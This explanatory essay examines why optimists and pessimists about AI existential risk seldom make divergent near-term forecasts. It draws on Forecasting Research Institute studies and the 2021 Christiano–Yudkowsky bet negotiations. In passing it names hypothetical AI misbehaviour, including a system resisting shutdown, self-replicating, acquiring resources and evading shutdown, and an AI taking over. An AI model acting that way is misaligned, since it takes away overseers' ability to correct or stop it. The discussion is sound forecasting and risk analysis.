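# Why AI Risk Optimists and Pessimists Rarely Make Different Near-Term Predictions

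## What it takes for a prediction to separate two views of AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. People who study this risk disagree widely about how likely it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists at the ends of the range. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

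AI risk optimists and pessimists mostly make similar forecasts for the next few years, even though their views are far apart. Kapoor (2025) expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. He wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with rivals who expect AI to transform the world within a decade, and they found that their near-term expectations largely converge. A prediction that does separate two such views is therefore valuable, and it has to meet more conditions than most proposed tests do.

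### The two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and studies of expert judgment, calls people "concerned" if they assign a high probability to an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century, and "skeptical" if they assign a low one. At the end of the institute's 2023 study, the median concerned participant put the probability at 20% and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that the population stays below 1 million, or yearly world output stays below $1 trillion, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

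"Pessimist" and "optimist" are looser names for the same camps. They can mislead, because many of the skeptics described themselves as worried. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Optimists and pessimists disagree more about causes and forecasts than about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. It then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for where each pair first diverged. Of these root disagreements, 40.1% were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. The exact shares deserve little weight, because podcast guests are not a representative sample and the sorting depended on the judgment of language models. The order is still encouraging for anyone who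 wants to test the two views, since evidence can bear on forecasts and causal claims in a way that it cannot bear on values.

### Why people look for near-term tests

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not settle the disagreement in time to be useful. A catastrophe would leave few or no people to learn from it, and if none happens, skeptics would not be proven right until 2100, long after governments and companies have decided how to build and regulate AI.

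Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on human forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within about two years. Track records therefore can't show how far to trust the same forecasters on a question that takes most of a century to resolve.

So people look for events in the next few years that could stand in for the distant one. A question about such an event needs an operationalization, meaning exact wording and a rule for judging the answer. Without it, each side can read its own expectations into the question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example "Will an AI resist being shut down?" A concerned forecaster who imagines a yes may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture harmless behavior that technically meets the wording. The two could agree that the answer was yes but learn different things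 from it.

### Divergent predictions, cruxes and questions that close the gap

A carefully worded prediction can still fail to separate the two views. People who propose tests often confuse three questions: whether the camps forecast an event differently, whether the outcome would change anyone's estimate of the risk, and whether it would bring the two camps' estimates closer together.

A prediction is divergent when the two camps assign clearly different probabilities in advance to an event that can be checked. In the 2023 study, participants estimated the chance that the US government would, by 2030, require testing of AI systems before deployment. The median concerned participant said 80% and the median skeptic 10%, the widest gap between medians on any question in the study. But with or without the rule, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was 21% and the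 skeptics' was 0.10%.

Participants spent at most ten minutes on that question and left no detailed reasons. One possible explanation is that regulation is an ambiguous sign. Mandatory testing may reduce the danger, but a government may have imposed it because it saw something alarming.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk, whether or not the camps disagree about what the answer will be. Another question in the study concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It was whether, by 2030, there would be an in-principle theoretical solution that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. Both camps' median forecast was 5%, which left no sensible bet to make between them. But a yes would have cut the median concerned estimate of catastrophe to 2%, while the median skeptical estimate would have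 stayed at 0.10%. The skeptical estimate may have stayed the same partly because, under the resolution rule, the concerned side would choose the judges.

Some writers call any event a crux if it would greatly alarm them, however unlikely they think it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They reserve "crux" for questions that still matter when the size of each possible change of mind is weighted by the chance of the answer that would cause it. They measure this using the value of information.

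A prediction can bring the two camps together only if they disagree about what will happen and largely agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give the hypothetical example of Alice, who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI sets off "transformative" economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it does not. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so once they find out in 2030, they will hold nearly the same view either way.

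| Question (resolves by 2030) | Chance of yes | Risk estimate after yes | Risk estimate after no |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on testing before deployment | Concerned 80%, skeptical 10% | 21% and 0.10% | 21% and 0.10% |
| In-principle alignment solution | Concerned 5%, skeptical 5% | 2% and 0.10% | 24% and 0.10% |
| Transformative growth (invented case) | Bob 44%, Alice 1% | 90% and 90% | 0.7% and 0.1% |

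The real participants found no question as useful as Alice and Bob's. One of their best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between their views, by a measure called the value of discrimination.

Learning the answer to a question can also push the camps' risk estimates further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question expected to do this a "divergent crux". The term is easy to confuse with a divergent prediction, which is a difference between the camps' forecasts before the answer is known.

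Researchers who test rival theories of consciousness have run into a similar difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes an experiment from an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree. The paper notes that if every theory has to predict an experiment's result, the experiment can end up testing something peripheral to the theories. A theory that is not the direct target may also need extra assumptions to yield a prediction, and its supporters then have little confidence in that prediction. The US testing rule looks like a similar case. Anyone can forecast it, but the forecast probably depends as much on the forecaster's views on American politics as on their views on AI.

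### Likelihood ratios and bits of credit

When optimists and pessimists make different predictions, the outcome may not change either side's risk estimate, but it may still help an onlooker decide whose forecasts to trust. How much it helps depends on the probabilities each side gave.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To compare two forecasters, we use their forecasts as the probabilities. Suppose Carol and Dan both put an event at 50%. The ratio is 1 whether or not the event happens, so the outcome gives no evidence about which of them is the better guide. If Carol instead says 60% and Dan says 30%, and the event happens, the ratio is 60 ÷ 30 = 2 in Carol's favor. An onlooker who gave them equal weight before should now give Carol twice as much weight as Dan.

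The logarithmic score turns such ratios into sums. Each forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability that he or she gave to what actually happened. In base 2, Carol's score is log₂ 0.6, or about −0.74, and Dan's is log₂ 0.3, or about −1.74. The difference is one bit. In general:

bits of credit = log₂ (probability the forecaster gave to the outcome ÷ probability the rival gave to it)

Each bit doubles the weight that a forecaster deserves relative to the rival, so two bits multiply it by four and three bits by eight. Bits from different questions can be added together if each forecast takes account of the answers already known.

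Carol can also lose credit. She gave a 40% chance that the event would not happen and Dan gave 70%, so if it doesn't happen, Dan earns log₂ (70 ÷ 40), or about 0.81 bits. Even if Carol's 60% is exactly right, she gains only about 0.28 bits per question on average. An onlooker who started with odds of a thousand to one against her would need about 36 such questions, on average, before giving the two equal weight.

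By this measure, the question on US testing separates the two views well. If the rule arrives by 2030, a forecaster at the concerned median scores three bits more than one at the skeptical median (80 ÷ 10 = 8). If it does not, the skeptic scores about 2.2 bits more (90 ÷ 20 = 4.5). The alignment question gives neither side an advantage because both medians were 5%, although a yes would transform the concerned camp's outlook.

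In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should trust a camp's risk estimate for 2100 if that camp turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

The same arithmetic gives another reason not to wait to see whether the catastrophe happens. If 2100 passes without one, the skeptics gain about 0.32 bits, because their median probability for that outcome was 99.88% and the concerned group's was 80%. That is less than Dan gains in the example above from one event that fails to happen. If the catastrophe does happen, the concerned group gains about 7.4 bits, but there may be nobody left to use that evidence.

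### One risk estimate, several disagreements

An estimate of existential risk combines answers to several questions, and two people can reach very different totals while they agree on some of the parts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its two groups differed on:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in all relevant domains;
- how commonly AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
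- whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how adequately society will respond to the dangers.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that skeptics tend to expect gradual change, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts.

A simplified calculation shows why the steps to catastrophe need separate bets. Suppose a catastrophe by 2100 requires powerful AI to arrive, acquire dangerous goals, and overcome whatever people do to stop it. Both groups in the 2023 study gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The study defined "powerful" as better than humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The other figures are invented. A pessimist might multiply 90% by 50% and then by 45%, and get 20%. An optimist might multiply 90% by 3% and then by 4.5%, and get 0.12%.

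If powerful AI then arrives, the 90% becomes 100% for both of them. Their estimates rise to 22.5% and 0.135%, and the ratio between the estimates stays the same. An early arrival could still matter indirectly, for instance if one of them thinks it leaves too little time for safety research, but a bet on the arrival date does not test that further claim.

In practice, the separate beliefs tend to go together. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and asked about each belief separately. Among the respondents, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Field used the correlations among the answers to identify two broad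 outlooks, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

Even with this clustering, being right about one belief doesn't show that the whole outlook is right, because the correlations leave room for mixed views. Field linked two beliefs wherever their correlation was at least 0.25, a modest threshold. For example, an engineer might expect very capable AI soon and also expect the off switch to work, while a philosopher might not expect such AI until 2080 but think it will then be fatal. If they bet on capabilities in 2030, the engineer, who is more optimistic about risk, may well win by forecasting faster progress.

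According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether widely distributed, well-behaved AI systems could make catastrophic failures recoverable. Evidence on the pace of progress can accumulate year by year, but direct evidence on recovery from a catastrophic failure would require such a failure to happen.

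How suddenly powerful AI arrives is also a separate question from whether it arrives. The AI Futures Project writes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that its biggest disagreement with those who regard AI as a normal technology is that it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and come out far more capable. We would learn something about the speed of AI progress by seeing whether this happens, but we still wouldn't know whether the resulting systems will do what people want.

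## The 2021 search for a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky began looking for an event on which their views of AI would lead them to bet against each other. Christiano researches AI alignment. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argued in online chats, which other researchers joined, and the transcripts were later published.

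Christiano and Yudkowsky both worried about the danger from AI. Christiano said he worried more about AI than about engineered diseases, because it is easy to damage the future by creating new competitors with different goals, while wiping out all life with a germ takes deliberate and competent malice. He thought the danger from AI had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff, which was what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. A bet between them might have shown who better understood how powerful AI would arrive, but a skeptic could have learned much less from it about whether the danger was real.

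### Two models of takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms or ends the human world. It is "slow" if AI has large economic effects years before it reaches that point, and "fast" if it does not. Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. On 14 September 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed their disagreement at length. Yudkowsky began with a running commentary on the essay, and Christiano then joined him.

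The essay contains a test of Christiano's view, which predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth. Christiano put the rate in 2021 at 3–4%, which would double output in about 20 years.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be worth a great deal of money, so companies would build and sell it. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, another company could have raised half that sum six months earlier, trained a less capable AI that still transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. By the time anyone could build the most dangerous systems, AI would be an industry with trillions of dollars invested in it,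 and a small team would find it very hard to leap ahead. Christiano also expected AI to take over AI research gradually. The field might first move twice as fast, then double its speed again after six months, and again after three more.

Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody died, all within seconds. He thought output was unusually hard to push off its trend because it combines so many products, each dependent on many others. But he thought a sufficiently powerful AI could ignore the human economy and start its own.

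He also argued that a technology with 95% of the right parts may have less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but grows if it leads to 1.001.

Christiano replied on chimpanzees that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems as useful as they can. In a later discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, another researcher, Carl Shulman, argued from the history of technology that very large jumps from a single new algorithm have been rare. Shulman expected AI progress to accelerate wildly anyway, as AI helped to improve AI. He thought that expecting a record-breaking algorithmic jump at just that moment meant assuming a second,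 separate miracle. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' airplane flew one day when earlier machines had not, and that nobody at the time could have predicted it from the history of transport.

On 21 September, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, helped them state the disagreement more precisely. The three discussed how long an AI would need to "foom", their word for improving itself explosively without human help. Christiano thought this time would fall gradually, perhaps halving each year, so an AI that could foom in two hours would arrive years after one that needed two years. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but he did not accept that it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

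This difference is precise, but nobody could observe it in 2021 because it concerns the order of events at a stage that neither man thought had begun.

### World growth above 10%

Christiano's most direct proposal, which came from his own test, was to bet that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. He thought this outcome very likely.

Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve. He asked only to exclude statistical rebounds, such as 10% growth following a pandemic year with none. His model didn't strictly rule out 10% growth, but he said that if AI clearly caused it, Christiano's story would seem to be coming true.

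The bet was hard to arrange because Christiano could collect if growth reached 10%, but if it never did, Yudkowsky's side would resolve only when the world ended. Christiano told him "you don't get to win until doom" and said they needed some way for Yudkowsky to earn credit earlier. Yudkowsky asked whether the fast-takeoff model had any signs observable before the end of the world. The most distinctive one would be an AI acquiring what Yudkowsky called the core of generality, the ability that let humans go from chipping stone axes to building nuclear plants. Christiano ruled it out as a basis for a bet because, on Yudkowsky's view, the end seemed to follow immediately. Yudkowsky replied only that in some sad scenarios Christiano might get to declare him right six months before the end.

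Regulation made growth an even worse test. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time was spent getting permission to sell it. He expected regulation to hold back driverless cars and machine-built houses too. An AI could therefore be very capable without adding much to measured output. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors left plenty of room for growth, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build them. Cotra made a similar point about chip design and shipping logistics, where few regulators or customers stand in the way.

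Neither persuaded the other, and the disagreement ruled out most of their possible bets. Christiano had hoped to use money as a general measure of whether an AI system mattered. The two found that their predictions no longer differed on this measure, because Yudkowsky did not expect a company to suddenly produce a hugely profitable AI, even if it could suddenly produce a lethal one.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made more progress on spending on AI than on revenue from it. Yudkowsky said that once spending on a single project to build general AI passed $50 billion, an observer should start to lean weakly toward Christiano. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion would be about 20 times more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, a likelihood ratio that would give Christiano about 4.3 bits of credit.

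The figure needed clarifying before they could bet on it, because Yudkowsky was talking about particular projects, while Christiano's own estimate of $10 trillion was for the total cost of reaching transformative AI, including chip factories and data centers. Christiano also noted that he had chosen his number after reading Yudkowsky's. He was willing to count low overall growth of AI as significant evidence for Yudkowsky, even though Yudkowsky's model allowed for it without predicting it, but he thought such signs would be hard to pin down.

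Several other candidate bets would have resolved too late to be useful. Both men agreed that a company preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including the mines and chips, would be strong evidence for Christiano's view. But on Yudkowsky's model, that would happen only after the world had ended, so again only Christiano could collect on such a bet.

A strict Turing test, in which skilled judges try hard to tell an AI from a person, failed as a bet for a different reason. Neither man expected an AI to pass one while the world was still ordinary. Christiano did not expect a pass before economic output had doubled in four years. Yudkowsky did not expect one before the end of the world, which he thought would come before any such doubling.

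### Income from Codex and the price of Nvidia's chips

In 2021, OpenAI had a new model called Codex that wrote computer code. Christiano expected its income to climb quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

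Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's smooth path. Christiano rejected those terms because he would lose the bet if the product flopped, which would surprise him no more than it would Yudkowsky. He wanted to set an income figure, with one of them betting that the product's income would exceed it and the other that it would fall short.

Yudkowsky then suggested that nobody should win if Codex stagnated, that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential curve, and that Yudkowsky should win if it looked jumpier. They did not find a way to measure jumpiness. Each also saw a reason income might look smooth even if the technology improved in jumps. Christiano noted that programmers might take years to adopt a tool that had improved overnight. Yudkowsky noted that competing sellers might drive the price down, so that their earnings would reflect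 only a small part of the value the tool produced.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's position amounted to saying that anything could happen. He had a point, because someone who spreads their expectations widely gives the smooth path a lower probability than someone who expects it, and should lose a little credit each time it happens. But we need both probabilities to calculate the loss, and Yudkowsky did not give one for Codex.

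Nvidia was a more conventional bet. Christiano said the company sold its graphics chips, which developers use to train AI, for about ten times what they cost to make, and he predicted that this markup would not last. He expected competitors to catch up, the cost of computing to fall, and Nvidia to do worse than other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky thought Nvidia's margin fitted badly with Christiano's picture of efficient competition, but he had no competing prediction. He said onlookers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, even if Yudkowsky had not taken the other side of the bet.

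They also struggled to find a fair comparison. Christiano suggested the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Yudkowsky objected that comparing two stocks is a noisy test, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could decide the result. Christiano volunteered that he had already lost one version of the bet. Over the previous year he had held mostly semiconductor companies instead of Nvidia, and they had risen 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said he liked the bet even more for the following year.

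### Guesses about translation and self-driving cars in 2024

By November, Christiano and Yudkowsky were trying a looser approach. They picked the year 2024, and Yudkowsky asked questions about it for Christiano to answer off the top of his head.

The first was whether he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median guess was a real-time translator about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person who listens and types out the translation. He expected speech output to be slower and more expensive, and he did not expect ordinary video-call software to include any of it. He guessed that Google would have a sizable lead, and that the field's total revenue would be tens of millions of dollars a year, because companies would give most translation away.

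Christiano guessed that they would disagree about translation, but Yudkowsky was not sure that they did. Yudkowsky thought that few people were doing ambitious research on it, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to understand text well enough for much better translation to be within reach. But he also expected better translation to earn little money, either because many firms would compete or because Google would offer it free. They agreed on the economics, which Christiano cared about most. The remaining difference was that Christiano put more weight on Google producing something unexciting, while he expected Yudkowsky to have a wider range of possible winners and products in mind.

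On self-driving cars, Christiano gave these figures for 2024:

- a one in three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving, in which case its market value would probably exceed $3 trillion;
- if Tesla had it, a two in three chance that its rival Waymo would also have rolled out to many cities;
- if Tesla did not have it, a 10% chance that Waymo would have rolled out to about half of the big US cities.

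He added that he did not know whether the numbers made sense. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know whether his questions did.

These forecasts are concrete, but Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for the same events, so the outcomes in 2024 could not show which of the two men predicted better. We could only score Christiano against a forecaster with no opinion. Compared with someone who said 50% on Tesla, he would gain about 0.4 bits if the company fell short and lose about 0.6 if it succeeded.

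In September, self-driving cars had already failed as a test of their disagreement over how abruptly powerful AI would arrive. Yudkowsky's example of a fast takeoff was a company whose AI could drive a car perfectly well but ended the world before regulators approved the car. Christiano expected self-driving cars to be on the roads everywhere by then. Yudkowsky attributed this to their differing views on when powerful AI would arrive, rather than how abruptly.

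### Jumps on benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use to measure their systems. If progress is jumpy, as Yudkowsky believed, scores should sometimes leap above their trend. Benchmarks also avoid the problem of regulation, since nobody needs a permit to run one.

On 21 September, Yudkowsky predicted that the time between an AI first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as he thought it had between chess and Go. Christiano was delighted and asked for a specific domain. He offered to predict how long AI would take to get from a typical high school student's level in mathematics to a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a subject they later bet on. But he too expected such progress to take years rather than decades. Yudkowsky worried that once someone collected the historical data, they would both claim the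 resulting trend as their own view and make the same forecast.

Christiano and colleagues then considered MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. Cotra asked why Yudkowsky would not bet that scores on it would beat Christiano's forecast. He answered that he could not know in advance which trend would break, just as he could not have said in 2015 that it would be Go. He wanted something like an option or an insurance policy, which would cost him a little in most cases and pay off if any of a large number of trends broke upward.

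Yudkowsky expected Christiano, who believed in smooth progress, to sell him this insurance cheaply. Christiano was willing to sell at slightly better than the market's odds. But he did not think jumps were nearly impossible, so his price was too high to tempt Yudkowsky.

Cotra tried again when the conversation resumed. She proposed choosing a basket of benchmarks and betting on whether more than a set number would break upward from their trends within two or three years. The test would measure performance against model size, so it wouldn't depend on when anyone paid for a bigger model. She offered to find someone to do the legwork.

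Yudkowsky agreed in principle but expected the bet to fail, because someone would first have to define a break in a trend, and then both men would estimate how common breaks were from the same past data. He also trusted benchmark trends more than trends in general, because developers work toward whatever people measure. He thought a person's sense of whether a model was intelligent would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

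They ran into the same trouble with changes in model design. Yudkowsky expected that a system would need at least one major new idea to get past GPT-3's limits, while Christiano thought larger models with modest adjustments would be enough. Christiano listed possible changes and asked which ones counted as major. Yudkowsky called so many of them large that, by Christiano's reckoning, the field was already producing more than one major change a year. Because such changes were already so common, counting them could not test which view was right. Christiano thought the more basic question was how much each change improved performance.

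Even past jumps in AI performance did not resolve the disagreement. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a clear break from trend. Christiano looked up the ratings and found that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year, while AlphaGo's successor was rated some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, his best guess was about 10 years ahead.

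Christiano conceded that DeepMind's Go program had a big lead. But few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind did, and he expected large jumps in fields that had received little investment. Yudkowsky suspected that, with hindsight, someone can always find a measure that makes a surprise look predictable.

The most promising suggestion seemed to be using superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, as a third party. Christiano thought he could beat them on most questions about machine learning. Yudkowsky was happy to default to their methods for the near term, so the two might bet wherever Christiano disagreed with the superforecasters. But Yudkowsky wouldn't promise to take the superforecasters' side. They had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed.

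### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view in EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, apparently reached a higher level of skill but needed 20 billion frames. A more efficient version of MuZero, which replayed past frames, needed 200 million. Yudkowsky saw this kind of program as the main route to general AI at the time. He said that if the result was as large as it looked, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the day.

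The size of the jump depended on how one measured it. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the paper claimed scores about 2.7 or 2.8 times those of the best previous method. Yudkowsky considered that figure meaningless. He wanted to know how many frames the older method would need to match the new one. He wrote to the paper's first author, who told him the team had not tested this systematically. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated from a graph in the paper that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames.

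Christiano found a fourfold gain unremarkable. He guessed that the efficiency of such programs had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain fit the recent trend. MuZero had not held the record on this benchmark. A program called SPR, from a much smaller academic group, was better at learning from few frames because it predicted more about what would happen next in the game, while MuZero was better at searching ahead for good moves. Christiano thought that anyone who combined the two would have beaten the record, and that few people had bothered because learning Atari games quickly has almost no economic value.

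He said he would have been surprised if a new team had made big progress after DeepMind had put a similar effort into the same problem and got nowhere. He would have given that a 10–20% chance.

Christiano discounted the result because of the lack of interest, but Yudkowsky thought the lack of interest was a reason to take it seriously. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on general AI emerging from the crowded, profitable part of the field, and Christiano agreed that it did. In Yudkowsky's view, general AI could come from a neglected area, where there could be large jumps.

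Christiano replied that work on anything close to transformative AI would be at least a thousand times less neglected than learning Atari games from few frames. A big commercial application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would have been truly surprised if the Atari paper had supplied a crucial ingredient for making robots work.

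On 4 November, the participants learned that DeepMind had published similar results, which made it seem less likely that outsiders had overtaken a leading laboratory. Beth Barnes, another participant, also reported hearing from a friend at DeepMind that the company had tried the main idea earlier, before it was focusing on learning from little data, and had set it aside when it did not help.

The next day Holden Karnofsky, who had been following the argument, was puzzled that it had continued after the estimate fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky explained that he had first assumed a jump of ten to a hundred times. A tenfold gain could drive the kind of abrupt takeoff he had in mind. But he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software progress and posed no challenge to Christiano's view.

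On 26 November Christiano argued that he deserved credit because the gain had turned out to be closer to the trend than Yudkowsky first thought, DeepMind had kept pace, and DeepMind had apparently not cared much about the measure. Yudkowsky accepted this and told him, "you win a Bayes point". Under Yudkowsky's model such a jump could happen, while under Christiano's it shouldn't, and it mostly hadn't.

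Christiano and Yudkowsky both treated the point as small. Neither had written down probabilities before the paper appeared, and nobody had established exactly how large the gain was. They agreed that the case belonged in a larger collection of cases. Yudkowsky said that even if progress came in jumps, Christiano would win a little credit most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more every year or two.

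Suppose, for illustration, that for each new result Christiano gives a 10% chance of a jump and Yudkowsky gives 20%. Each result without a jump gains Christiano log₂ (90 ÷ 80), or about 0.17 bits. Each jump gains Yudkowsky log₂ (20 ÷ 10), or one bit, which is about as much as Christiano gains from six results without one. Yudkowsky comes out ahead over time only if jumps make up more than about one result in seven. One paper is very little evidence about that rate. Christiano and Yudkowsky had neither the list of results chosen in advance nor the agreed definition of a jump that they would have needed to estimate it.

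### The growth bet Christiano offered later

Christiano later offered a bet on economic growth. He thought there was a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, so he would break even on average if he won three dollars for every dollar he risked.

The offer improves on the September 2021 version in two ways. It requires four years in a row, so a single rebound after a recession or a pandemic would not count, which addresses Yudkowsky's objection. It also has a deadline, so the bet can end without a catastrophe.

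The bet requires less growth than the test of slow takeoff in Christiano's essay. Four years of 10% growth would raise output by about 46%, while the essay's test requires it to double, so he could win the bet before growth met that test. The 25% is also not his probability of a slow takeoff, because powerful AI might arrive after 2045.

The deadline does not fully solve Yudkowsky's problem. He could collect if people were still alive in 2045 and no such run of growth had occurred, but in that world AI would have neither transformed the economy nor killed people on the scale he feared. If growth stayed on trend until the world ended abruptly, as he expected, he would have been right about the bet but unable to collect.

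## The mathematical olympiad bet, 2022 to 2025

One of the bets that Christiano and Yudkowsky considered in 2021 did end with each of them publishing a number. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

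### The terms

Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI could win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that contest. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, so both thought it probably would not happen.

Yudkowsky and Christiano took the time limits and other conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Yudkowsky objected to its rule that developers must release the AI publicly before the contest. He thought the bet could resolve "no" under this rule even if the ability existed, so he gave his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's version required a system that existed before the contest began. They did not settle this difference at the time.

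Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads. He defined the hardest problem in advance as usually problem 6, but problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

Solving the hardest problem was closer to what Christiano doubted than winning gold was. A contestant can win gold with five correct solutions, and in some years with four. A computer can also solve many geometry problems and inequalities by long mechanical calculation, where a teenager would need insight. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought Christiano's two probabilities should be further apart. He pointed to the 2015 olympiad, where a specialized program might have scored 35 points without being close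 to able to solve problem 6.

Christiano's snap judgment was that gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He later attributed his first guess to a habit of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for a machine. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the claim of Christiano's that he disagreed with most, which made it more likely to be one of Christiano's mistakes.

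Some readers thought both men's estimates were too low. One gave 30%, and another expected most people working in deep learning to give more than 16%. But *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a series of public forecasts in which the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. Compared with those forecasts, even Christiano's 8% was not unusually cautious.

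### What a win was worth

We can score the bet with the formula for bits of credit. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂ (16 ÷ 8), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂ (92 ÷ 84), or about 0.13 bits. Someone who had trusted them equally before the bet would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if no AI won one.

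A gold was stronger evidence than no gold would have been, because both men expected no gold and that result would have done very little to distinguish them. The bet was also weak evidence on average. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, the expected evidence in his favor was about 0.05 bits. An onlooker who started with odds of a thousand to one against him would need about 200 such bets before giving the two men equal weight.

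Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to give a higher probability. He suspected that Yudkowsky would feel entitled to more than one bit if an AI won gold, and thought Yudkowsky should risk losing more if none did. At 30%, for example, Yudkowsky would have earned 1.9 bits from a gold medal and lost about 0.39 without one. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano recorded the prediction as exactly 16%.

He was also uneasy about the arrangement because he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky took the more extreme position, but they had looked for one and not found it.

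One commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong a response to a question neither man had studied much. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 (0.07 bits) if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano's by 1.005 if Christiano won. The commenter would also have given Yudkowsky more credit for a gold medal in 2022 than for one in 2025, which the bet's terms did not do.

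Christiano largely conceded. He defended the arithmetic as correct for a system that weighted forecasters purely by their scores. But the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while onlookers wanted to know whose general view of AI was right. He agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, and moved the passage about doubling into a footnote.

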